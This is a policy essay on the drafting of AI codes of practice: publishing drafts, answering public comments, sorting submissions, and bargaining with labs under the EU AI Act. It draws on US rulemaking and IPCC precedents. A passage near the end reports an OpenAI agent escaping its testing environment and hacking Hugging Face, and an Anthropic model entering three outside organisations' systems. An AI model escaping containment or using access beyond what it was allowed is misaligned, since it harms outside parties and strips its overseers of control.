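Some parts of a draft may be unsafe to publish. A measure on biological weapons, for example, may need a list of tasks that testers set the model, and publishing the list could help an attacker or help a lab train its model to do badly on those tasks. The drafting body can put the list in a closed annex and publish the clause that refers to it, along with the names of everyone who has read the annex. Labs will need to see at least part of the annex to comment sensibly. Experts from a government institute, and at least one academic with security clearance and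 no ties to a lab, should get the same version on the same day. The independent reviewer should decide what goes into the annex, because a lab might claim that details are dangerous to publish when they are only awkward for the lab.

Copyright is a problem only for bodies that sell their texts, and the EU publishes its codes of practice for free. Several national standards bodies already let people read drafts online for free during the public enquiry, and they could do the same for earlier versions.

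### A minimum rule

The drafting body should publish every version on its website at a time it has announced in advance. Nobody outside the drafting team and its support staff should get it earlier, including ministries, trade associations and companies that are deciding whether to sign. If a draft leaks, the body should publish it the same day.

Each version should come with a marked-up comparison with the previous one. When drafters reorganise a text, nearly everything in the comparison looks new, so they should also publish a list showing where each old clause went and which ones were removed. For the third draft of the EU's code, that list would have included the dropped checks on third-party datasets.

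Every substantive change needs a published reason and the name of whoever requested it. Executive Order 12866 is a partial American precedent. It requires an agency that has issued a significant rule to identify the substantive changes made since it sent the draft to OIRA, and which of them OIRA suggested. Agencies have complied unevenly, but the work is routine.

A change is substantive if someone could comply with the old wording and break the new one, or the other way round. This test covers deletions, which American courts tend to allow. A lawyer who knows nothing about AI can usually apply it. Any change to a number, a deadline, a definition or who decides should count as substantive unless the drafters show otherwise.

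After the last open round, the drafters should make no substantive change without holding another. Comments on that round could prompt more changes and so more rounds. To prevent this, the extra round can cover only the clauses the drafters want to change and set out in full every wording they might adopt. They then choose one of those wordings and give their reasons, with no further round. Ten working days should be enough. The chairs of the EU's code had time for such a round, because 102 days passed between the end of comments on the third draft and the final text.

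Officials can enforce all these rules without the labs' help by checking dates and comparing files. But the rules don't give a small group more hours to read, and they don't help anyone verify a lab's claim. A lab could also hold back its ten-week claim until the extra round, when people have little time to answer, so the rule on evidence has to apply there too.

### One clause through three versions

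Here is how measure 4.3 might develop under this rule. The wording and the events are invented.

| Version | Measure 4.3 | Change | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | The signatory tests each new model for its usefulness in building biological weapons before releasing it. | New clause | The AI Act requires providers to evaluate these models and mitigate systemic risks. |
| Second draft | The signatory tests each new model for its usefulness in building biological weapons before releasing it, and repeats the test after every major update. | Adds repeat tests | Two university groups commented that an update can add abilities that the first test could not have found. |
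| Third draft | The signatory tests each new model for its usefulness in building biological weapons before releasing it, and completes a repeat test within six weeks of every major update. | Adds a six-week limit | Lab A asked for a repeat every two years because the test takes ten weeks. The reviewer found that six of those weeks were spent waiting for a contractor. The drafters allowed the remaining four weeks and two more as a margin. |

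Lab A didn't get the two-year interval, but it can see why and can reply to the reviewer's finding before the text is final. The academics, who may think six weeks is too generous, can do the same.

Now suppose that comments on the third draft have closed, and Lab B tells the chair that nobody outside a company can say which updates are major. The chair wants to replace "every major update" with "every update that the signatory considers major". This adds only four words, but the change is substantive and needs another round, because a lab that skipped a test after a big update could break the old wording and comply with the new one by deciding that the update was minor.

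Lab B may have a point, because "major" is vague. The drafters could publish both wordings along with a third that uses a fixed trigger, such as an update that increases the model's training compute by 10%. Before the drafters choose, an engineer at a rival lab might then point out that some updates add dangerous abilities with very little extra compute.

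## Answering comments so that volume does not decide

An engineer at a rival lab who knows that a cheap update can add dangerous abilities may send the drafters one comment, while dozens of companies ask for a looser clause. If the drafters count comments, or skip the ones they find awkward, her warning will make no difference. US rulemaking and the IPCC both require drafters to respond to comments like hers.

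### The American duty to respond

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments and publish a short statement of a rule's basis and purpose. It doesn't require them to reply to comments, so the courts added that duty. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) cites *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) as an early example. The Food and Drug Administration had ordered processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism, and the industry commented that this would ruin smoked whitefish commercially. An appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor, partly because the agency had left this vital question "completely unanswered". The court didn't have to decide whether the industry was right.

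In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Lower courts mostly treat a comment as significant if it is relevant and would require a change to the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies need not answer comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. The test does not depend on how many people sent the comment. The Federal Communications Commission once went ahead with a plan to let broadcasters own more stations in one market after receiving more than a million comments, about 99.9 percent of them opposed.

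Courts also check an agency's reasons, and can strike down a rule if the agency overlooked an important problem or gave an explanation that doesn't fit the evidence. Judges can do this without knowing more about the subject than the agency does, but it can be hard to tell whether an answer was good enough. A conservation group once warned the Treasury that a tax rule might discourage people from donating rights over their land. One appeals court ruled in 2021 that the Treasury had answered too briefly, but another ruled in 2022 that the same comment was too vague to need an answer.

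Well-funded opponents can also use the duty to challenge rules in court. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a plan to cut air pollution that drifts across state lines. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but legal disputes cut the number to 12. The majority thought the agency had not properly answered an objection that the smaller plan might no longer be cost-effective. The four dissenting justices replied that only one comment in a huge file had raised this objection, and ambiguously.

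Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), a US law firm, explains in a guide to writing adverse comments that agencies may drop controversial parts of a rule if they can't prepare a legally sufficient response in time. Copying the duty to respond to comments for AI rules would carry the same risk. A lab that wants drafters to remove a repeat-testing clause could send them forty technical objections in the last week, and removing the clause would be the easiest way to answer all forty.

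A body drafting AI rules can fix most of this with two additional rules. Before it drops a clause, it should have to answer the people who supported the clause as well as those who opposed it. And if a lab has not shown its evidence to the independent reviewer, the body should only need to send a one-line reply saying so.

### Two rounds and a check at the IPCC

No court enforces the IPCC's rules, but its authors still have to answer everyone who comments. Outside experts review the first draft of a report, and experts and governments review the second. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts normally have eight weeks to comment, and at least six unless the member governments decide otherwise. Each government has to send one integrated set of comments per report, so a country with ten interested ministries still counts as one reviewer.

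IPCC authors respond in writing to every comment on both drafts. After the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the responses. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment Report, including 51,387 on the second draft of the volume on physical science. Its report on cities is due in March 2027, and the first draft drew more than 32,000 comments from 1,365 reviewers in late 2025, according to the IPCC.

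At the IPCC, review editors check how authors answer comments. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who can't be authors or reviewers of the material they check. The *Guidance Note of the Role of Review Editors* (2017) asks them to read every comment on their chapter, attend two author meetings and file three written reports. In the second report, they judge whether the authors gave substantive comments on the first draft proper consideration. Governments receive the third with the other papers for approving the IPCC report.

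Some published responses are only a word or two, such as "Noted", which meets the requirement to respond but tells the reviewer nothing. An AI drafting body should be required to give a reason whenever it rejects a point.

Drafters of AI rules should also publish comments sooner than the IPCC does. A glaciologist who disagrees with another reviewer's comment can check the same published papers, so little is lost if the comment stays private for a year or two. But when a lab comments that its test takes ten weeks, the people who could contradict it need to read the claim while the text can still change. US agencies routinely post comments online during rulemaking. Drafters of AI rules could publish all comments on the day a round closes and all replies with the next draft.

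The IPCC's entry requirement is another feature to avoid. The IPCC asks reviewers to describe their expertise when they register, and a UK government page on an earlier report describes the process as "not a public review". The requirement is fairly easy to meet, and the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, notes that the cities report needs people with local and Indigenous knowledge as well as engineers and economists. But labs employ a large share of the people who would qualify as experts on frontier models, so an expertise test would increase the labs' share of the comments. It is better to let anyone comment and sort the comments afterwards.

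Review editors would suit an AI code well. With two for each drafting group, a code organised like the EU's first one would need eight. They could do the job without seeing a lab's records, as could an appeals panel limited to procedure.

### What comments change in practice

Researchers have studied public comments on US federal rules for decades without agreeing on how much they matter. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters, unlike others, influenced the content of the final rules. Their influence grew with their share of the commenters, which suggests that volume can matter even where agencies have to give reasons. Earlier studies had found little evidence of a bias towards business. The 2006 sample is small and old, and a correlation can't show whether agencies gave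 in to businesses or businesses made better points.

In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise, Alexander Love examined how agencies used public comments in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love concludes that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will survive in court.

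An agency that rejects a bad argument and explains why has done what the duty requires, so the two-thirds figure is not a failure rate. But it does mean that how often the drafters mention a lab is a poor measure of that lab's influence.

*When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro's Mercatus Center study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a different policy. They wrote their most detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy because of those comments. A long reply can therefore mean that the agency fears a lawsuit and does not intend to change the policy.

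The text of a rule can still change a great deal after it is proposed. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that researchers should count individual duties instead of comparing whole documents. The main result, given in the title, doesn't show who caused the changes, since agencies also hear from their lawyers, the White House and companies they meet privately. But the same count would be easy to run on successive drafts of an AI code.

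Some evidence suggests that a comment's quality matters more than its author's status. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission on its proposed rules between 2010 and 2022. The agency responded more to better comments, but no more to committee chairs and majority party members than to others. However, members of Congress are unusual commenters, and the study covered only one agency.

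### Who brings the evidence on AI

Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar who worked on the study of the EPA's air toxics rules, has argued that companies can gain control of a rule by submitting large amounts of complex technical information, which she calls information capture. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, we would expect their comments to be full of evidence.

Tran and colleagues found in their study of AI dockets that businesses cited fewer sources than universities or civil society groups did in comments of the same length. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

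Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did and more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour, with firms describing their experience and associations making the legal case. But the associations cited no more research than the firms did.

The team also checked whether commenters cited their own work. About half of business comments did, which was not reliably different from other groups. Thirty-eight organisations produced 55 percent of the self-citations, and only 10 of the 38 were businesses. Among businesses' self-citations, 64 percent were to preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, but that figure rests on only 117 citations.

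These results weaken the claim that comments alone let the industry control the information. Tran and colleagues cite a separate survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. That preference should have favoured universities and civil society groups, whose comments were better documented.

The study, however, counts citations without examining whether they support the commenter's point, and many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so they have no outcome to compare. A source counted as a "website" can be a detailed technical report or a company blog post. The team left out comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and removed extra attachments, where a company might put its data. Only 165 submissions had extra attachments, so removing them probably changed little.

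The study also can't measure what labs gain from private contacts or from claims that nobody can check. For example, it would count a lab's statement that "the test takes ten weeks" as zero evidence, even though that statement could determine what the clause says.

### Floods of comments

A company without better evidence can still win by sending long technical submissions, which look respectable but exhaust the people who read the comments. A chair needs most of a day to read a hundred pages from a law firm, and the important request may be near the end. US agencies have some protection because courts don't expect them to find buried points. Drafters of an AI code can get the same protection by asking everyone to submit a form with one row per point, giving the clause, the change wanted, the reason and the evidence. They could read attachments only when a row refers to them.

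Mass comment campaigns are less respectable and usually less effective. Research that Tran and colleagues cite finds that they have little measurable influence on final rules. When the FCC considered repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a college student on the other side generated more than 7 million with software.

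Discarding campaign letters would be wrong. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American group that favours stronger regulation, points out that individuals who borrow a group's wording are doing what companies do when they pay professionals to write their comments. The comparison is fair, so if a thousand identical letters from citizens count as one argument, the papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical words about discrimination should too.

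AI tools make it much easier to submit many comments without repeating the same text. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew them. Today's models write far better and can give every comment a different story.

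Software that looks for matching text won't catch letters that a model has reworded. Tran and colleagues treated two comments as duplicates if they were more than 90 percent similar, which worked for the letters in their files, but a model can reword a letter enough to fall below that threshold in seconds. Banning AI-written comments wouldn't help either, because nobody could enforce the ban, and an NGO with one policy officer probably gains more from a writing assistant than a lab with six.

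If drafters count arguments rather than letters, five hundred rewordings of the same letter count as one argument. It is harder to deal with a company that asks a model for five hundred different objections, each relevant enough to need a reply. Drafters can limit the number of points each organisation may make on each draft, with a company, its subsidiaries and its paid consultants sharing one limit. The average reviewer of the IPCC's cities report made about 23 comments, so a limit of 25 would seem enough for most people. The limit might also lead labs to drop some of their weaker objections.

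### Ten questions at a time

By contrast, the working groups for the EU's code usually answered the ten questions with the most upvotes on Slido. Suppose 300 people join a call. Sixty vote for a question about the date of the next draft, and three vote for a question about whether anyone has seen the logs behind the ten-week claim. The second question ranks 25th, so it goes unanswered.

Voting is a sensible way to choose which questions to answer in one hour. But the organisers had every question in writing, so they could have published answers to the rest a few days later. The chairs did not publish a reply to each written submission either.

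### Sorting 350 submissions

This example shows how sorting by argument might work. The numbers are invented, though each of the first two drafts of the EU's code received close to 350 submissions. For simplicity, all 350 submissions in the example concern measure 4.3 in the second draft, which would make labs repeat the biological weapons test after every major update.

A simple count gives 194 submissions against repeat tests, 155 in favour and one that takes no side. A drafter in a hurry could report that 55 percent of respondents opposed the clause. Staff who sort the same pile by argument get this:

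| Argument | Submissions | Sent by | Evidence | Drafters' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat tests would bankrupt European start-ups | 160 | Small firms, using a letter from Trade Association B | None | The clause covers only the most powerful models, and none of these firms makes one. The next draft will say so clearly. |
| AI could help terrorists, so labs should test constantly | 140 | Members of the public, in varied wording | News articles | This is a good reason to test, but it doesn't show how often. |
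| The test takes ten weeks, and a repeat would find nothing new | 14 | Three labs and eleven trade associations, in identical wording | Lab A's logs, shown to the reviewer in confidence | Six of the ten weeks were spent waiting for a contractor. An update can add abilities that the first test could not have found. |
| A faster method takes three weeks | 2 | Two university groups | Published method | Promising, but nobody has tried it on the largest models. The reviewer will examine it. |
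| Labs wait for contractors because they book late | 1 | A testing contractor | Booking records | Accepted. The next draft allows four weeks for the test and two more as a margin. |
| No reason given | 33 | Various | None | No reply needed. |

The 350 submissions contain five arguments. Fourteen companies and associations submitted an identical paragraph, which counts once, as does the start-up letter. Lab A belongs to Trade Association B, which wrote the start-up letter, so 174 of the submissions trace back to the labs and their associations. A headcount would have left out the most useful submission, which came from a contractor.

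The totals still belong in the table. If 160 small firms mistakenly believe that a clause applies to them, the drafters have written it badly. 140 worried letters are relevant to a question of values, such as how much risk the public should have to accept. People who write letters are not a representative sample, though, so drafters who want to know what the public thinks should pay for a survey.

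Sorting comments on a whole code takes much longer than sorting comments on one clause. If 350 submissions made 23 points each, staff would have about 8,000 points to sort. At three minutes each, that would take 400 hours, or nearly two weeks for six people. If those points came down to 800 distinct arguments and each reply took half an hour, replying would take another 400 hours, or about 31 hours for each of thirteen chairs. The chairs of the EU's first code had three weeks after comments on the first draft closed. That would have been just enough time for this work, with almost none left to rewrite the text. Six weeks would be more realistic.

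AI tools can speed up the sorting. Tran and colleagues used Google's Gemini to pull citations out of comments, and it found about 90 percent of the citing sentences that human readers had marked. That is good enough for a first pass. But a missed argument could leave someone without a reply, which is more serious than a missed citation in a study of thousands of comments. It is also odd to use a lab's model to summarise objections to that lab. A drafting body should pick a model from a company that the code doesn't regulate, if a good enough one exists, and have staff check the results whichever model it uses.

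The students who classified the EPA's changes for Wagner's study often disagreed, so two people should sort each submission separately and discuss any they sort differently. The drafting body should then publish the groups, listing every submission under its arguments, and give people a week to object.

The worst mistake would be to sort a comment with an unusual argument into a large group. The contractor's letter mentions the same ten weeks as the fourteen identical letters, so a tired staff member could easily file it with them. The drafters would then never see the booking records, and probably nobody but the contractor would notice.

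## Approving the text when companies can refuse to sign

Suppose the drafters of measure 4.3 sort their comments well, find the contractor's letter, keep the repeat test and give labs six weeks to finish it. After the last round of comments closes, Lab A tells the Commission that it will sign the code if "six weeks" becomes "two years". Lab A has no new evidence, but the Commission may agree anyway because it wants Lab A's signature.

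Few people are around to object when the text is up for approval, because most participants stop hearing from the drafters once comments close. Officials, meanwhile, keep talking to the companies they hope will sign. The Commission published the EU's code for general-purpose AI 23 days before the duties it explains took effect, so it would have had almost no time to write a replacement if the companies had turned the code down. Companies also know that a voluntary code looks like a failure without famous names on it, however good the text is.

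### Why a lab signs

A lab signs a code, even one it dislikes, if following the code costs no more than the fallback rule, which is whatever applies to a company that refuses. Following the code means paying for tests and staff and delaying releases. Refusing also costs money, because the company's lawyers have to prove some other way that it obeys the law, officials ask it more questions, and it may run a higher risk of a fine.

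In an invented example, refusing to sign would cost Lab A €40 million a year, Lab B €60 million and Lab C €90 million. Any given code costs all three labs the same, and a stricter code costs more. If the code costs €40 million a year, everyone signs. If it costs €50 million, Lab A drops out because refusing saves it €10 million. Drafters who need every lab to sign therefore can't go above Lab A's limit of €40 million, although Lab C would have accepted a code costing more than twice as much.

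| Situation | Fallback costs (A, B, C) | Most a code can cost | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | 40, 60, 90 | 40 | A, B and C |
| All three must sign, stronger fallback | 70, 90, 120 | 70 | A, B and C |
| Two signatures are enough | 40, 60, 90 | 60 | B and C |
| Two signatures are enough, stronger fallback | 70, 90, 120 | 90 | B and C |

In the second row, officials have promised to inspect the models of any lab that refuses to sign, which adds 30 to each lab's fallback. The ceiling rises to 70 and no lab leaves. This works only because the increase applies to Lab A. If it applied only to Labs B and C, the ceiling would stay at 40.

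The third row restores the original fallback but drops the need for unanimity. The code gets stricter and Lab A refuses to sign. The public benefit is less obvious. Total spending is 120 whether three labs spend 40 each or two spend 60 each, so the outcome depends largely on whether Lab A spends its 40 on safety or on lawyers. If Lab A is the most careless of the three, a strict code without it could be worse than a mild code with it.

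Real drafters don't know the fallback costs. Lab B can claim that 40 is its limit too, and outsiders can't check that claim any better than the ten weeks. Lab B risks little by bluffing if the drafters need every company to sign. Otherwise, they can publish a code that costs 50, and Lab B then has to sign after all or bear its fallback cost of 60.

The labs could also refuse together. Officials who can inspect one company thoroughly may struggle with three at once, so the extra 30 per lab might shrink to 10. Refusing would then cost Lab A 50 instead of 70, which gives it a reason to persuade the others to refuse too. Lab C would probably sign anyway, because refusing would still cost it 100 and signing only 70.

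Lawmakers can avoid guessing at these costs by making the fallback as demanding as the code and adding the work of proving compliance. A company that refuses to sign would then have to achieve the same results by its own methods and convince officials that it has, which will usually cost more than signing, however strict the code is. The remaining limit on strictness is that a lab can leave the market. That threat is real in Europe, where Meta said in 2024 that it would hold back some of its models because of the regulatory environment.

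### Meta's refusal and the EU's fallback

Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code. On 18 July, eight days after the final text came out, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, confirmed the refusal, citing legal uncertainty and measures that he said went far beyond the AI Act. Google and Microsoft had made much the same complaint about the drafts, but both signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI also signed. No big Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

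If the chairs softened anything to win Meta over, it didn't work. Meta may have been hard to please because, in Nemitz and Oueslati's view, US companies used refusal to show support for the US government, which had turned against European digital rules. Goodwill in Washington would offset some of the drawbacks of refusing, and a company that values it highly is in Lab A's position whatever the code contains.

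xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected strongly to the copyright chapter. Letting companies sign chapter by chapter is sensible because a dispute over copyright then doesn't undermine the rules on testing. But each lab may sign only the chapters that are easiest to follow, so the fallback has to apply to every chapter separately. It does in the EU, so xAI still had to show that it met the Act's copyright and transparency duties.

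The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, had three provisions for a code that companies rejected or that never appeared. The first covers individual companies that refuse. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that doesn't follow an approved code or a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. This shifts the burden of proof. For most of the drafting, the labs benefited from their private knowledge, because officials had to accept or disprove a lab's claim that a test was impractical. A company that refuses the code has to open its own records to prove that it complies, so secrecy becomes a disadvantage. The Commission added some pressure in July 2025, when its guidelines warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

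The second provision let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" within the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that a committee of member state representatives votes on. The Act doesn't specify what general validity means for a company that never signed.

The third applied if nobody had finished a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The Commission could then write common rules for providers itself, again by implementing act. It did not need to, because it and the AI Board confirmed on 1 August that the code was adequate.

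These are decent fallbacks in principle, but they were weak during the bargaining in spring 2025. The Commission couldn't fine a provider of a general-purpose model until August 2026. It would also have had to draft the common rules, and the member states voting on them had already heard from Google. A lab that expected the drafting to take many more months could reasonably assume that refusing would have few consequences for the first year.

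### Did the Commission underplay its hand?

Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was bargaining badly. Some people in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission could instead adopt the code without the companies' signatures, perhaps in a stricter version, and make it the official measure of compliance. Companies that wanted to sell in Europe would have to meet the Act's requirements whether or not they signed. The two also guessed, without citing a case, that American judges might treat ignoring the code as negligence.

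They wanted the Commission to move from the first row of the example's table to the last, meaning it would stop needing every company to sign and would put those that refused at a serious disadvantage.

The case for seeking signatures is stronger than they allow, mainly because the duties applied from August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. During that year, a promise was the best it could get from any company. A company that has signed also finds it hard to argue later that the measures are impossible. Labs could have challenged an imposed code in the EU's courts and waited for a judgment before changing anything. A code can also cover conduct that the law may not, as long as the companies agree to it.

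However, this argument for wanting signatures doesn't justify weakening the text to get each one. The Commission could have published the same version for everyone, given companies a deadline to sign and refused to reopen the wording. It could also have announced early that the last public draft would become the basis for common rules if the process failed. A lab that disliked the third draft would then have had to improve it with arguments, since stalling would have led to the same text in a binding form. Drafters might be tempted to pad a draft that works as a threat, but the member states' vote and the rule that every clause needs a published reason would provide some protection.

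Outsiders can't tell how much the Commission conceded to get signatures, because the last changes came with no record of who had asked for them.

Comparing the number of signatures doesn't settle much either. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) says more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to the labelling code. The list for the general-purpose code is much shorter, but labelling duties apply to far more businesses, so the longer list could simply mean that more companies had a reason to sign.

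### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its AI Office's first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", to 24 August. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

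If that is right, it matters a lot for the bargaining, because a company that refused to sign would face the contents of the code plus the work of proving equivalence, making refusal more burdensome than signing. This is one lawyer's reading, though, and his firm represents providers.

The Commission's choice of targets is more awkward. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission sent some providers no request about safety because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. It did send questions about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.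 So it isn't clear whether Meta, the obvious test of what happens to a company that refuses to sign, received any request.

Talking to a regulator informally is an easy way for companies to avoid a formal request, and nobody outside can see what they said. The same problem could come up later. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that before ordering a provider to act, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A lab that dislikes a code written by 1,000 people could refuse to sign it and negotiate a private version with a few officials. The rules on recording private contacts should therefore continue after the code is final, and the Commission should publish any commitments it accepts next to the clause of the code they replace.

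Signing the code did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny for long. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both of them requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

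Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports doubt about how far the Commission's powers extend when a model escapes from a test. If the law does not cover what happens inside a lab's testing environment, the fallback for that part of the code would be almost useless, and labs would be held to it only if they signed.

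Staffing is the other weak point. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. If five labs refused at once, the unit would have about seven people for each, with nobody left for the other providers. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer one question at one willing company.

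The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a provider or ordered a model off the market yet, but four months is too short to conclude that it won't. The next time anyone revises the code, the labs will know from experience what happens to companies that refuse to sign. The Commission should want at least one of those companies to have had to prove its compliance in full by then.

### Governments at the IPCC

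The IPCC also has a last stage where interested parties can hold up the text. Governments accept the underlying report as a whole, without editing it. They then meet for several days to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. Staff project each sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the scientists who wrote the report explain whether the evidence supports them. Difficult passages go to smaller groups that report back.

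Requiring consensus among governments limits how strong a text can be, just as requiring unanimity among labs does. In 1995, oil-exporting countries resisted a sentence about an "appreciable" human influence on the climate, and the meeting settled on "discernible". In 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that delegates had deleted almost 75 percent of the text in his part of the summary, taking out whatever made any one government uncomfortable.

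Long meetings also wear people out. The 2023 session to approve the IPCC's synthesis report ran about two days over, and some delegates from poorer countries had gone home before it ended.

But governments have to keep the summary consistent with the underlying report, and the authors are in the room to object if they don't. In practice, governments can cut a true statement but can't insert a false one. The material they cut in Berlin stayed in the full report, where anyone could read it. Authors sometimes adjust the wording of the chapters after the meeting to match the summary, so the protection isn't absolute.

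An AI code has no underlying report that a bad last-stage change would contradict. The independent reviewer's findings could serve that purpose if the drafting body published them before the bargaining started. Suppose the reviewer has found that Lab A's test takes four weeks when it doesn't have to wait for a contractor. The Commission could still give Lab A its two years, but the four-week finding would be public, and the Commission could not cite the ten weeks as its reason. This works with five labs as well as with fifty, provided the reviewer saw the logs earlier.

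The IPCC also shows who should control the wording. Governments approve its summary, while oil companies can only observe or try to influence a delegation. Accepting Lab A's proposal to change "six weeks" in return for a signature would let a regulated company bargain directly over the text, which the IPCC doesn't let Aramco do.

### The Commission's check on standards

Harmonised standards have a different last stage, because no company has to sign them. After the standards body finishes its text, Commission officials decide whether it meets the law's requirements. They can refuse it or allow it to be cited, possibly with restrictions.

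ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, failed this check partly because of its definition of risk and partly because it had a different purpose. It describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI in line with its own objectives. Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system that makes sure each high-risk product complies with the law. Among other things, the provider must have procedures for testing the AI system before, during and after development, managing data, monitoring the product once customers have it, and reporting serious incidents. A company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 well and still sell a hiring tool that breaks the Act.

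The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, even though it had a deadline to meet and accepting the standard would have saved money for large companies with a certificate. It could refuse partly because it didn't need anyone's signature afterwards.

Refusing delayed the work, though, and the standards as a whole ran late. Gardhouse and colleagues record that lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The missing standards were one of the main reasons the Commission gave for a delay. The fallback for a late standard was therefore no duty at all for a year or two, and a company that wanted this outcome only had to work slowly.

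The Act does have a better fallback in Article 41, which lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate. A company that doesn't follow these must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power for high-risk systems before lawmakers granted the delay. Drafting the specifications alongside the standards, and publishing them on the day the deadline passed, would have removed most of the benefit of being slow, but it would have needed staff the Commission may not have had.

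### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles on AI with no fallback. King Charles III had brought industry leaders together in September at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that "further confidential discussions" followed, which the foundation facilitated. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and civil society. The foundation stated that the principles don't aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

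It is unclear whether anyone signed. LaCasse calls the companies signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relying on the BBC. Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the five-page document has no list of signatories, and the foundation's announcement refers only to participants.

A lab that rejected the principles would have lost little beyond an invitation to Buckingham Palace. When labs lose so little by refusing, the example predicts a text that requires little of them, and the headline principles mostly fit. They include "AI is an essential engine of human progress" and "prudence at the frontier is common sense", which no lab will have to hire anyone to comply with.

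Some of the detail is firmer. According to Faisal, the text reserves certain choices for people, such as whether to kill someone, convict them, lock them up or refuse them treatment. But this mostly binds armies, courts and hospitals, which buy AI models rather than train them. That may be why the labs could accept it, although academics and civil society groups were also in the talks and may have pushed for it.

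The principles may still be useful because, as Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out, campaigners and politicians can quote them back at a company that behaves differently. The same article cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Labs have good reason to prefer this kind of document, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praising the initiative because "it looks beyond regulation".

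The drafters of the principles weren't trying to write a code of practice, so it would be unfair to judge the result as a failed one. The risk is that a government later treats the principles as a code and decides that detailed rules are unnecessary, even though the labs helped to write the text in private, with no public draft and no comments. Britain, at least, says it wants more. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a global agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. The G20 works by consensus, so an agreement there would go no further than the least willing government accepts.

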